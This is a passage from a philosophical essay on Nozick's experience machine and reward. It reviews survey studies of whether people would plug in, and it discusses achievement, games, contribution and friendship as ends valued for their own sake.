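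*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a survey of students in four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) preferred reality.

Felipe De Brigard had already suggested that people prefer reality because they believe they are in it. In his reversed version of the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and tells you that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He then asks whether you would like to unplug.

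De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, to imagine that they were already living in an experience machine and could unplug. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to unplug. When he said that they were in reality prisoners in a maximum security prison, 13% did, and when he said that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives only the 13% figure, which makes people seem much more willing to stay in the machine than the full results show.

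De Brigard attributes the results to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for whatever one already has. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he also mentions risk aversion and points out that some people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. However, Rowland (2017) observes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the scenario doesn't remove status quo bias but only makes it favour the machine.

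Weijers tried to balance the two sides with a scenario about a stranger called Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked 77 students which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and everyone else, and 55% recommended the machine.

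Rowland replied that many of these students may have valued reality but valued pleasure more. He therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 online workers. Of these, 73 chose reality and 8 chose the machine, and seven of the eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

This survey comes closest to offering the device that would give the same rewards as the biologist's research. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection. Participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that participants did not have to give up any happiness to choose reality. Someone who thought there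 was even a 1% chance that reality matters would therefore choose it, so the result shows which way people lean but not how much happiness they would give up.

In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) again asked people to choose for themselves. He told 140 American online workers that they had already tried the machine, that it was vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life, and that it would free them from illness and disability. He again told them to ignore the effects on other people. This time 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 workers that all their family and friends had already moved into machines and would be out of reach whatever they chose. Of this group, 68% said they should accept.

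| Survey | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers: Nozick's 1974 machine | 79 students | 16% |
| De Brigard: already inside, real life not described | 24 students | 46% |
| De Brigard: already inside, really a prisoner | 24 students | 87% |
| De Brigard: already inside, really a rich artist | 24 students | 50% |
| Weijers: for Boris, who is happier in the machine | 77 students | 55% |
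| Rowland: for Boris, who is equally happy either way | 81 online workers | 10% |
| Weijers: for oneself, with other people still outside | 140 online workers | 42% |
| Weijers: for oneself, with family and friends in machines | 101 online workers | 68% |

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. In their study, 29% of participants said they would use a machine like Nozick's, 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% would take one that improved how well they functioned. Someone who takes the experience pill still sees the world as it is, and can go on working and seeing friends. The 53% result therefore doesn't establish that most people would take the direct route if it came without a tank, because wanting to feel better while keeping one's life doesn't imply that the feeling was the purpose of that life.

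Most of these participants were students or American online workers. Science in Poland's *Not everyone wants to be happy, study finds* describes a much broader study of nearly 20,000 people in 61 countries, led by the psychologist Kuba Kryś. The researchers asked people what level of life satisfaction would be ideal, rather than asking about a machine, and the answers were higher in richer, better educated and more democratic societies. Life satisfaction is not the reward signal, so this doesn't directly test premise 2, but it is a reason not to assume that people everywhere would answer as students in New Zealand or North Carolina did.

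### Habit, distrust and other people

De Brigard's results allow a rough estimate of how much status quo bias explains. Suppose that everyone either prefers reality wherever they start, prefers the machine wherever they start, or stays where they are. In Weijers's test of Nozick's scenario, 84% chose reality when they started there. In De Brigard's reversed version with no description of real life, 54% chose it when they started in the machine. The difference gives

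$$84\% - 54\% = 30\%$$

who simply stay put, along with 54% who want reality and 16% who want the machine. The two surveys used different students in different countries, and De Brigard's group had only 24 people, so the true figure could be quite different. The scenarios also differ in how much pleasure they promise.

An earlier round of Weijers's surveys gives a cleaner comparison. In it, 75 of 124 students (60%) recommended the machine for Boris when he had already spent half his life in it, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) when he hadn't. The 12-point difference is on the edge of statistical significance. Status quo bias may not explain all of it, because students given the first version were also told that the machine had given Boris most of his happiest moments.

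Distrust of the machine explains some refusals too. About 34% of the students who turned down Nozick's machine gave reasons that conflicted with the story, such as a worry that it would break down. Weijers classed another 10% as overreacting to the story, for example by calling the machine scary or unnatural, and 9% said it would be depressing to come out every two years. If we discard these answers and count every acceptance as sound, about 31 refusals and 13 acceptances remain, so 70% of the remaining students still prefer reality. However, people's stated reasons may not be their real ones.

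Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löhr's *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* found misreadings of this kind in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the machine.

Other people appear to matter more than either habit or distrust. In Weijers's later survey, acceptance was 26 points higher when the scenario put family and friends out of reach, although he had told participants in both groups to ignore the effects on others. In De Brigard's scenario, a person who unplugs loses everyone she has ever known. According to the abstract of *Experience machine experiments*, Basil Smith thinks that a wish to keep these relationships may explain De Brigard's results as well, and that this wish may be perfectly rational.

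Philosophers use the machine to test whether anything besides pleasure makes a person's own life go better, so they usually treat duties to others as a distortion. One philosopher in Löhr's study wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", which breaks the rules of the thought experiment and can be useless as evidence about well-being. But the answer bears directly on premise 2, because it can still be good evidence about what she wants. If a woman stays out of the machine for her son's sake, rather than to avoid guilt that the machine would make her forget anyway, she ultimately wants something other than her own reward.

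### A pill for discovery

Nozick's machine changes many things at once, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, discusses a simpler offer. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him he wouldn't take one. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that the real thing couldn't compete, and Yudkowsky replied that in that case he would make sure never to take them.

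Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that gave him the joy of scientific discovery without the discovery, even though he accepts that it would give him more joy. If he is right about himself, joy isn't all he wants from science. But he thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it. He also wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them.

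One reader doubted that a pill could produce the feeling of discovery, because the person would look for the discovery and find none. People do sometimes wake at night feeling that they have solved something, write it down, and find in the morning that the note makes no sense. A pill that also prevented this check would have to produce a false belief, which would make it a small experience machine.

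Byrnes separates these components with the example of a mathematician who hopes to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. He considers how she would respond to several offers.

| Offer | Is there a real proof? | Did she find it? | Does she believe she found it? | Good feeling | Admiration | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She solves it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | This is what she hopes for |
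| Someone secretly gives her the solution, and she takes the credit | Yes | No | No | Some | Yes, under false pretences | Some people would accept |
| She gets a false memory of solving it | No | No | Yes | Probably | No | She refuses |
| She gets only the good feeling | No | No | No | Yes | No | She refuses |

Solving the problem and secretly receiving the solution differ only in who did the work and what follows from that. Someone who turns down the secret solution therefore wants to find the proof herself or to deserve the admiration, which is close to Nozick's first reason. With the false memory, she would believe she had found a proof but wouldn't have one. If she refuses it, she wants more than a sense of having succeeded. The last offer doesn't include even the belief, and is the closest of the four to the rat's electrode. Byrnes imagines her asking whether it would be something like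 cocaine, and declining when she hears that it would.

None of these offers distinguishes wanting to find a proof from wanting there to be one. Telling them apart would require a case where a rival solves the problem and gets all the credit. A mathematician who was delighted would have wanted the theorem itself, while one who was crushed would have wanted to be the person who proved it.

Byrnes suspects that the mathematician's desire to solve the Riemann hypothesis grew out of two innate rewards, one for satisfying curiosity and one for being admired by people who matter. He thinks she would happily take a pill certain to lead to both, because she would assume it meant solving some other important problem. So the Riemann hypothesis may be replaceable for her, but only by another problem that she solves. His explanation fits premise 1, since reward shaped what she wants, but she still refuses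 reward offered by itself. These are his guesses about an imaginary mathematician, and it would be easy to survey real ones.

### Before and after

All these refusals come from people who have never used the device. Someone who had used it might choose differently, because a first try can change a learner's value function, as it did for the robot at the switch. Stock could have replied that Yudkowsky should try one pill before deciding.

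In a version of the machine by the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene, the user wakes in 2659, and a woman in a white coat tells her that the life she remembers is a program she selected forty years ago. The company interrupts the program every ten years to check that she is satisfied. She chose to continue the last three times, and now she must choose again. Greene wanted to counter status quo bias, but his story also raises the question of how much those three decisions should count against a refusal she might have given before she first entered.

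She can't judge the machine neutrally either before she enters or after she leaves. Before she enters, she doesn't know what it is like and is attached to the life she would lose. Afterwards she knows, but she has spent decades forming attachments inside it. Her contentment while the program runs doesn't show that she approves of the machine, because she doesn't know there is one.

A person's later verdict on an electrode is even harder to trust, because if the current mainly increases wanting, they will ask for more whether or not they are glad to have it. The woman with the thalamic electrode kept changing her mind about having access to it, so she gave no consistent verdict.

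It is reasonable to trust her later verdict over her earlier one if the machine left her better informed, for example by showing her that life inside is less lonely than she had feared. But people would also approve of a pill whose only effect was to make them want more of it, even though it had taught them nothing. The earlier verdict isn't always more trustworthy either. A man who never wanted children may adore his daughter, and few people would say that his earlier indifference was the better guide.

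One partial test is whether an accurate description of the experience would have changed her mind beforehand. If so, her later verdict probably reflects information. If only exposure to the device could have changed her mind, the device may have replaced her old desires with new ones. The test isn't conclusive, because some experiences are hard to describe to anyone who hasn't had them.

Premise 2 depends only on the biologist's present answer, even if a week with the machine would change who she is and how she answers. The disagreement between her two answers matters much more for premise 4, because judging which life is better requires deciding which answer to believe or finding some other standard.

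### Desire, value and the hedonist's reply

People who would refuse the machine while believing that it would give them more reward are counterexamples to premise 2. It doesn't follow that what they want instead is worth having. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the fact that most people value wealth doesn't make it a mistake not to value it. A better argument, according to the encyclopedia, is that the best explanation for why so many people care about reality for its own sake is that it is valuable for its own sake. Nozick similarly wrote that a connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that this is why we desire it.

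Hedonists can explain the refusal another way. In 2000, Matthew Silverstein argued that pleasure determines how all our desires form, including the desire for reality. In ordinary life, people who keep track of what is really happening usually do better than people who deceive themselves. Someone rewarded for this since childhood will come to care about reality, and will still care when a philosopher describes the one case in which it doesn't benefit her. Her refusal would then be a result of her upbringing and not evidence about the value of reality. In 2009, Sharon Hewitt added that people can't see where such intuitions come from and may not find out by thinking harder about them.

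This reply seriously challenges Nozick's inference about value, but it doesn't save the indirect-route argument as a whole. If pleasure trained the biologist to care about reality, and she now gives up pleasure for it, then she wants reality itself. That is Garson's reinforcement hedonism, and it is incompatible with premise 2. A defender can use this explanation to protect premise 4, but only by admitting that people ultimately want things other than reward.

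To keep premise 2 as well, the defender has to claim that people who refuse the machine are still after pleasure. They might be avoiding the distress of plugging in. Nozick told readers to ignore this distress because it would last only moments, but people put off going to the dentist to avoid similarly brief distress. Ainslie's hyperbolic discounting would explain the mistake, because a few minutes of dread now can outweigh years of bliss later.

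If this version is right, people who refuse to plug in today should be much more willing to sign a binding contract to plug in next year, when the dread and the bliss are both far away. They should also recommend the machine to strangers, whose dread they don't feel. Löhr notes that surveys have found some people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter. But when Rowland described life in the machine and life in reality as equally happy, nearly everyone chose reality for the stranger, which their own dread can't explain.

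Someone could also be wrong to refuse the machine. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought that a person might never take the discovery pill because of how her mind works, even though it would make her life go better. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino studied views about what is good for people by having participants choose on behalf of others whose beliefs differed from the truth. For 42% of participants, another person's welfare didn't depend on what that person believed. For 22% it depended only on beliefs, and 29% gave weight to both beliefs and reality. So about 70% thought that reality matters to how well someone's life goes, even if the person never finds out.

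A hedonist can explain away those answers in the same way as the refusals, by saying that a lifetime of useful contact with reality produced them. But evolution and upbringing also shaped the conviction that pleasure is good, and the hedonist doesn't give it up for that reason. The hedonist needs to explain why a history of reward discredits one conviction but not the other. The usual answer is that anyone can tell pleasure is good just by feeling it. That may well be true, but it supports only the claim that pleasure is one good thing, and premise 4 requires it to be the only one.

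## Achievement and long projects as ends in themselves

Premise 4 of the indirect-route argument holds that a pursuit is worth only the reward it yields. Anyone who rejects it has to name something else worth having, and achievement is an obvious candidate because people give up so much comfort for it. Philosophers were slow to consider it. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, points out that Roderick Chisholm's 1968 summary of Western thinking about intrinsic value listed pleasure, love, knowledge and beauty but not achievement. The philosopher Gwen Bradford set out to fill this gap in *Achievement* (2015). On her account, the effort of the long route is part of what makes it worth taking.

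### Difficulty as part of the value

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that culminates in a product. The product need not be worth anything by itself. For example, climbing Everest is a great achievement even though standing on top of it does nobody any good.

Riding to the summit in a helicopter isn't an achievement, because it isn't difficult for the passenger. Flying the helicopter there would be an achievement, and only one pilot had done it when Bradford wrote about the example. Difficulty depends on the person, so a man with one arm achieves something when he ties his shoelaces. Achievement also requires competence, which rules out flukes. In *Failure*, Bradford imagines a man who has never played golf swinging while facing the wrong way, and a bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. Luck can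 still play a part in an achievement, as it did with penicillin, if people understand well enough what they are doing.

Bradford uses *perfectionism* to explain how difficulty can be good even though most people avoid it when they can. On this theory, which has roots in Aristotle, it is good for people to exercise characteristically human capacities. Reason is the usual example, and she adds the will, which includes the ability to exert effort. Difficult work exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason. An achievement combines the two in a single process, which she thinks gives it more value than they would have separately.

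If Bradford is right, the biologist's twenty years of malaria research are part of what is good, so a wire that gave her the same reward in an afternoon would not give her the same good. The indirect-route argument treats the research only as a means to the reward, which implies that the wire would be better because it is faster. Similarly, an engineer who spent ten years building herself a perfect electrode would achieve something by building it, but using it would not add to that achievement.

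Length alone adds nothing, however. According to von Kriegstein, Bradford counts only effort above a certain intensity, because otherwise a trivially easy task would become extremely difficult if it went on long enough. If $e_t$ is the intensity of effort in hour $t$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the difficulty of a task is roughly

$$D = \sum_t \max(0,\ e_t - \tau)$$

Suppose only intensity above a threshold of 5 counts. Three hours at an intensity of 8 then add up to 9, while a thousand hours at 4 add up to zero. Many of the biologist's afternoons, such as those she spent labelling tubes, may therefore have taken effort without adding anything to the total.

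### Pointless difficulty

If difficulty is good in itself, there should be some reason to wash clothes on a washboard. Bradford accepts this. People bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and she thinks that what people do in their spare time is a good guide to what they find worth doing for its own sake. But the reason is weak, and almost any other consideration outweighs it, including the value of greater achievements such as raising a family.

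This reply is more convincing in the laundry case than in the malaria case. Suppose the biologist finds a cheap plant extract in her second year that cures the disease. Few people would think she had even a weak reason to ignore it and carry on the hard way. Bradford can say that she does have such a reason, but the lives at stake outweigh it so heavily that nobody notices it. Her account has a similar problem with art heists, which can also be difficult and competently carried out. Von Kriegstein points out that her account still allows an evil achievement to be good on balance if it is impressive enough.

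The source of the difficulty also matters. Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, discusses an example from Bradford's book in which two novelists write equally good novels. Smith has the usual frustrations, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog and finds the writing agonising. Bradford considers Jones's achievement the greater one. Hirji responds with an example of two equally gifted poets, adapted from Virginia Woolf. William, who has an education and free time, writes masterpieces. His sister Judith, who has chores and a forced marriage, manages some middling sonnets on scraps of paper.

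On Bradford's account, if Judith struggled more than William, her achievement has more *essential value*, the value it has simply as an achievement, even though his poems are worth more as products. The account also implies that her achievement would have had less essential value if she had shared her brother's advantages and written great poetry. This is a strange result for a theory about developing human capacities, since Judith never got to develop hers. Hirji observes that much of her effort went into being able to write at all, rather than into the poems.

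Hirji's objection is convincing against the claim that more difficulty is always better, but it doesn't undermine the claim that achievement is good. The malaria parasite's resistance to drugs is an obstacle that is part of the biologist's task, whereas a colleague who hides her reagents makes her work harder without making it more worth doing.

### Effortless skill

When a virtuoso violinist plays a Paganini caprice without difficulty, the performance still seems like an achievement. Bradford replies that it is an achievement relative to talented violinists in general, but not for him. Similarly, she has to say that winning an Olympic gold medal was no more of an achievement for Michael Phelps than swimming a mile was for a third-grader who tried just as hard.

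Hirji argues that a violinist who has practised a very hard piece for months can be proud of how easily he now plays it, because the ease shows how far he has developed his skill. Bradford could reply that the achievement lies in the practice, but if the violinist injured his wrist just before the concert, he would have achieved less despite having done all the practice. Hirji therefore proposes that an achievement is a competent process that tests the limit of any of several capacities, including the will, musical ability and creative ability. She compares the violinist with Aristotle's virtuous person, who does the right thing without having to fight temptation.

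On Hirji's view, effort isn't essential, so the ease of using an electrode is no objection to it. But the view still leaves room for another objection to the indirect-route argument. The violinist plays with ease because he is using an ability he spent years developing, whereas pressing a button uses no such ability, and a rat can do it as well as he can. The objection is then that the electrode's user isn't doing anything that draws on what she is capable of, which is probably a better criticism than the one Bradford's account allows, that the electrode is too easy.

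### False success

Suppose the biologist dies happy, believing that her drug works, when a contaminated sample produced her results. She has had the same reward that a real success would have given her. If only her own reward counts, which is what people usually mean by premise 4, her career was worth as much as if the drug had worked.

Bradford's original account comes uncomfortably close to this view, because it counts a difficult and competent process as an achievement even when it misses its goal. In *Failure*, she adds that capacities have purposes. Practical reasoning is for attaining ends, and attaining them is an additional good. Getting the opposite of what one aimed at is bad in itself, not just the absence of a good.

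She explains the opposite of an aim by noting that many aims involve a contrast. A runner in his first marathon wants to run the whole course rather than stop and walk. If he walks, he has failed, but if officials cancel the race because of a tornado, he has neither succeeded nor failed. The biologist presumably wants a drug that works rather than one that only seems to. If so, she fails if the drug only seems to work, whereas a trial that ends for lack of money is more like the cancelled race.

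How bad the failure is depends on how much the outcome counts compared with the effort. Bradford describes several possible weightings, and the table illustrates three of them with invented numbers.

| Weighting | Drug works | Trial ends early | Drug only seems to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort counts 10, outcome adds or subtracts 2 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Effort counts 2, outcome adds or subtracts 10 | 12 | 2 | −8 |
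| Effort counts 10 only if she succeeds, outcome adds or subtracts 2 | 12 | 0 | −2 |

Bradford leans towards something like the first weighting but doesn't consider the question settled. Real success is better than false success on all three weightings, even though the two feel the same. But on the first, the deceived biologist keeps most of the value of her work. This weakens achievement as an objection to Nozick's experience machine. Users would lose only the smaller part of the value if the machine let them really think and exert themselves, though they would lose all of it if the machine only made them believe they had tried.

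These judgements rest on perfectionism, which Bradford assumes without argument, as von Kriegstein notes. A hedonist can explain away people's admiration for effort and true success in the same way as their refusal of the experience machine. But the hedonist must still accept that the deceived biologist's career was just as good for her as it would have been if she had really found a cure, which many people find harder to believe than perfectionism.

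### Korsgaard's two distinctions

A defender of premise 4 might point out that the biologist's successes always raise her reward signal, and infer that they are valuable as a means to it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gave a reason to distrust this inference. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that people often confuse two questions about value:

- Do we value the thing for its own sake, or for the sake of something else? This is the distinction between *final* and *instrumental* value.
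- Does the thing have its value in itself, or does its value come from another source? This is the distinction between *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* value.

Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one wouldn't swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, and they might list it alongside travel or peace of mind among the things they have always wanted. They value it as an end, but its value isn't intrinsic, because nobody would care about coats if people didn't feel the cold.

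Korsgaard distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic goods, and ends from means. She warns that if we confuse these two distinctions, anything that is good because it is pleasant becomes a mere means to pleasure. If we keep them apart, solving a puzzle might be good as an end even if it is good only when someone enjoys it. Someone could therefore believe that nothing would matter in a world without reward, and still deny that reward is the only thing that matters.

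Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, adds the example of Rudolph, who values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. The ring has effects, such as making him uneasy when he sees it while flirting, but he doesn't value it for those effects. Similarly, a good result can raise the biologist's reward signal without that being why she values it.

None of this shows that research is worth valuing as an end. Langton also mentions the miser, who foolishly values money for its own sake. A defender of premise 4 could say that the biologist has made the same mistake with discoveries, because reward has followed them so often that she now takes them for the real good. To answer this, we need a reason to think achievement is worth valuing as an end, beyond the fact that she values it that way.

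Korsgaard holds that a coat can be good as an end partly because it is useful. In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Miles Tucker objects that the coat can't have final value at all. On one common account, a thing has final value only if its value doesn't derive from the value of something else. The coat is useful because warmth is good, so its value derives from the value of warmth. If achievements were good only because pleasure is good, the same argument would rule them out as ends.

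But Tucker allows a possible exception for complex things that get their value from their own parts. Achievement, as Bradford understands it, fits this exception. Exercising the will and reason is part of achieving something, not a result of it, so an achievement can have final value even if the coat can't. A defender of premise 4 would have to deny that these exercises are good, since Korsgaard's critics give no reason to treat them as means.

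### Whether final ends are only useful

In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (2009), Harry Frankfurt starts from the idea that means get their value from the ends they serve, and argues that final ends are themselves useful because pursuing them fills a life with activity that has a point. A person who cared about nothing for its own sake would have no reason to use any means, so she would have nothing worthwhile to do. She would be bored, and Frankfurt regards serious boredom as a dulling of the mind as well as an unpleasant feeling. The philosopher Nandi Theunissen similarly holds that final ends give meaning and point to what people do, and so enable them to flourish.

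This may seem to make the ends instrumental after all. If the biologist needs the fight against malaria to give her days a purpose, the fight looks like a means to purposeful days, in much the same way that caring about the cards is a means to reward in Ainslie's account of solitaire.

However, the benefit comes from *having* the end, not from achieving it. The biologist gains a life's work by caring about malaria, and she would lose that work if the disease disappeared. If she wanted only to be busy, she should hope that malaria isn't eradicated in her lifetime. As with suspense in Ainslie's theory, she can't get the benefit without really caring about the disease. So she has a reason to be glad that she has this end, because it is useful to her, but it can be useful in this way only if she already values it for its own sake.

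Frankfurt's argument helps less in deciding which ends deserve this devotion, since someone who cared passionately about counting blades of grass would have plenty to do. It does favour ends that take a long time and require varied work, because an end that could be achieved in an afternoon would leave little to do afterwards. For Frankfurt, as for Bradford, the biologist could lose something by taking a shortcut, even if she reached the same result.

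### Projects that end when they succeed

A drawback of long projects is that success ends them. Aristotle distinguished activities such as seeing, which are complete at every moment, from processes such as building a house, which are incomplete until they are over. *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?* (Dietz, 2023) summarises a related distinction from the philosopher Kieran Setiya's 2014 work on the midlife crisis. *Telic* activities, such as solving a maths problem, have a built-in end point, while *atelic* activities, such as going for a walk, don't.

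Setiya finds something tragic in a life built around telic activities, because each step towards completing them is a step towards destroying what gives the life meaning. If the biologist eradicates malaria, she will lose the project she has lived for. Setiya advises caring more about the atelic side of such projects. The biologist can value investigating how parasites work, which no single success will finish.

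*The Person As Input*, an online essay, uses this distinction against the electrode, arguing that it skips the activity and goes straight to the result. Its author once used a cheat code that made him invincible in the computer game Doom. After about ten minutes he was bored, and he started using more codes just to get to the end. He concludes that people want to *be playing* a game, whereas they want to *have* a clean toilet, and that wireheading treats emotions as things to have, like the clean toilet.

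One reader objected, correctly, that this gets wireheading backwards, since a person at the electrode wants to be having the experience, not to have finished it. Pleasure from a wire is as complete at each moment as Aristotle's seeing, so the biologist's work can't be better merely because it is atelic. The essay's stronger point is that players shape what happens to them in a game, while the wire leaves the person out of the process. This is close to Hirji's view because it counts the player's use of their own abilities as part of what is good.

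### Games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but won't carry it there by hand. The rules forbid that efficient method, and she accepts them because there would be no golf without them.

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen argues that people often take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. He calls this *striving play*. A striving player has to try to win, because otherwise there is no struggle. But once the game is over, she can let go of the goal and truthfully say she had a wonderful evening even though she lost.

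Games are a problem for both sides. Anyone who thinks effort is only a drawback has to explain why players refuse shortcuts. The natural explanation is that they want the enjoyment of playing, and the rules are a good way to produce it. This is plausible for many games, but it creates a problem for those who see achievement as an end in itself, because a goal that completely absorbs a player can turn out to be a means to something else. The biologist might likewise be a striving player without realising it.

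The disease researcher's reaction to a rival's success would be some evidence of what she wants, as with the mathematician who hoped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. We could also ask whether she would be equally happy working on an invented disease that posed equally hard problems. If she wouldn't, she wants something more than the struggle.

Even pure striving play doesn't establish premise 4. The player takes up the goal for the sake of the struggle, but Nguyen allows that the struggle may be valuable in itself. A climber who doesn't care about reaching summits might still refuse a pill that gave her the feelings of a hard climb, as Yudkowsky refused the discovery pill, because she values the climbing and not just how it feels.

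### Work that makes no difference

Suits imagined a utopia in which machines do everything useful, so people have only games left to play. One of his characters protests that people like doing scientific research "to some purpose, you know, not just for the hell of it".

Alexander Dietz takes this protest seriously. He defines a *contribution* as an achievement that makes the world better than it would otherwise have been, and argues that contributions are especially important to how well a person's life goes. In his version of the Sisyphus myth, the gods let the boulder stay at the top of the hill, where it will become part of a temple. But they also send Heracles, who could easily push it up himself. Sisyphus can still push the boulder, and it will still be difficult, but the temple can be built without him. Dietz worries that machines could eventually put everyone in this position.

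Dietz's more ordinary example is an entrepreneur whose yogurt becomes very popular. She wakes one night and realises that, without her, people would be eating some other yogurt and be no worse off. Dietz grants that she has achieved something, but he finds her doubts perfectly sensible. They would be hard to justify if premise 4 were true, because she had all the reward of success until she started thinking about it. A hedonist would have to say that the only thing wrong is her distress that night.

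Dietz's standard can seem too strict. If two laboratories would each have found the same malaria drug without the other, neither made a difference by his standard, even though the drug exists because people worked on it. But he doesn't claim that such work is worthless. He needs only the weaker claim that a life contains something more if the work was needed.

Sisyphus could try to make himself needed by sending Heracles away. Dietz thinks this would be futile because the temple would have been built anyway, so Sisyphus's actions as a whole make no difference. Similarly, the biologist can't make a real contribution by suppressing a rival's cure. Games are different, since a climber can make the ascent of Everest a real achievement by refusing the helicopter.

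Heracles and the electrode are both shortcuts, but only Heracles gets the temple built. If the biologist cares about children with malaria, she should welcome someone who can cure them faster, even though she loses her chance to contribute. The electrode would not cure them, so her concern for them gives her no reason to welcome it.

A defender of premise 4 could accommodate much of this by counting everyone's reward, not just the biologist's. Her career would then be worth far more than an hour at the lever, because the children she saves would have rewarding lives. But the career and the lever would no longer be two routes to the same reward, since most of the reward from her career would belong to other people. The remaining disagreement would be about whether saving those children makes her own life better even if she never hears of it.

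## Relationships as ends in themselves

A malaria drug saves lives whether or not anyone enjoyed developing it, but a friendship rarely has a product of that kind. Two people who have had dinner together every Thursday for thirty years may have produced nothing by it, and if asked why they do it, they will probably say they enjoy it. This makes relationships a promising case for the indirect-route argument. Premise 2 implies that each friend ultimately seeks their own reward in the other's company, and premise 4 implies that the friendship is worth only that reward.

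### What friends love in each other

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, held that people value many friendships for what they get from them. In a friendship of *utility*, such as one between business partners, each loves the other for what he can get from him. In a friendship of *pleasure*, each loves the other because he is good company. In a friendship of *character*, each loves the other for the person he is and wishes him well for his own sake. Friendships of utility and pleasure end easily, because people stop being useful or amusing. Friendships of character last, but they are rare and take a long time to form.

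Aristotle thought that friends of character also find each other pleasant and useful. If he was right, the pleasure of the Thursday dinners doesn't show which kind of friendship they belong to. Aristotle's best evidence that some love isn't for the sake of a return is that mothers who give their children to others to bring up go on loving them and are content to see them do well, although the children don't know them and give them nothing back. A defender of premise 2 can reply that seeing the children do well is itself a reward. But it would reward only someone who cared how they were doing, and Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument gives some reason to expect parents to care about this for its own sake.

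In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976), the philosopher Michael Stocker asks you to imagine that you are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when Smith comes all the way across town to see you again. You tell him what a good friend he is, and he answers that he is only doing his duty. You take this for modesty, but as he goes on talking, you realise that he means it. He came because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more, not because he likes you or because you are friends.

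Smith did everything a friend would do, and his visit was probably just as cheering until he explained himself, but it was not the friend's visit you took it for. Stocker used this example to criticise ethical theories that place all value in duty or in general happiness. He argued that anyone who always acted for the sake of what these theories call valuable would have no love or friendship, since both require the other person to be part of what one values.

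His example works for reward as well as duty. Suppose Smith says instead that visiting you improves his mood more than going to the cinema. This is more flattering, because people like their friends to enjoy seeing them. But if he only wants to improve his mood, he will go to the cinema instead whenever a film would improve it more.

Woodcock (2010) argues in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship* that Stocker may have identified a real psychological problem but did not refute modern ethical theories. Smith's case doesn't refute premise 2 either, because it shows what people hope for from a visitor, not what visitors want. If premise 2 is true, every visitor is like Smith but hasn't admitted it or doesn't know it. Railton's sophisticated hedonist, for instance, could sit by the bed without thinking about his own happiness. To find out what such a visitor wants, we have to offer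 him the reward without the friend.

### The replacement test

Suppose someone offers to replace the biologist's oldest friend with a stranger who would give her exactly the same feelings. She would laugh as much and find as much comfort in a crisis. The change would be painless, and the old friend would be no worse off. As with the device that would match the reward of her research, refusing would show that she wants something besides the feelings, most obviously her friend.

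Nozick's experience machine offers a similar trade, but people might refuse it because they want to live in the real world. In this case, the stranger is real and would genuinely come to care about her, so a refusal is better evidence of attachment to a particular person.

The test gives different results for different relationships. Almost anyone would accept an equally good replacement for their accountant, and many people would accept one for their tennis partner. Premise 2 may therefore be roughly true of the relationships that Aristotle classed as based on utility or pleasure. But the premise covers all relationships, so one friend she wouldn't exchange is enough to refute it.

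A hedonist might say that a woman who refuses to exchange her friend for a stranger may doubt that the feelings would be the same, since the stranger wouldn't remember the winter when the two friends shared a freezing flat. That doubt is sensible about any actual replacement, but it doesn't explain her refusal if she accepts that the feelings would be the same. A hedonist might also say that experience has taught her to dislike the idea, because people who readily exchange their friends end up with few of them. Like Silverstein's explanation of why people care about reality, this may explain her loyalty, but it doesn't make it a desire for reward.

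A different worry is that she might be attached to her friend's qualities rather than to her friend. Aristotle's account raises this worry because other people have good characters too. Some people would accept a perfect duplicate of a friend, just as funny and kind, with the same apparent memories of the flat. Others would object that the duplicate was never in the flat. Philosophers disagree about which attitude is closer to love. This disagreement doesn't affect premise 2, because neither wit nor a shared past is the biologist's own reward.

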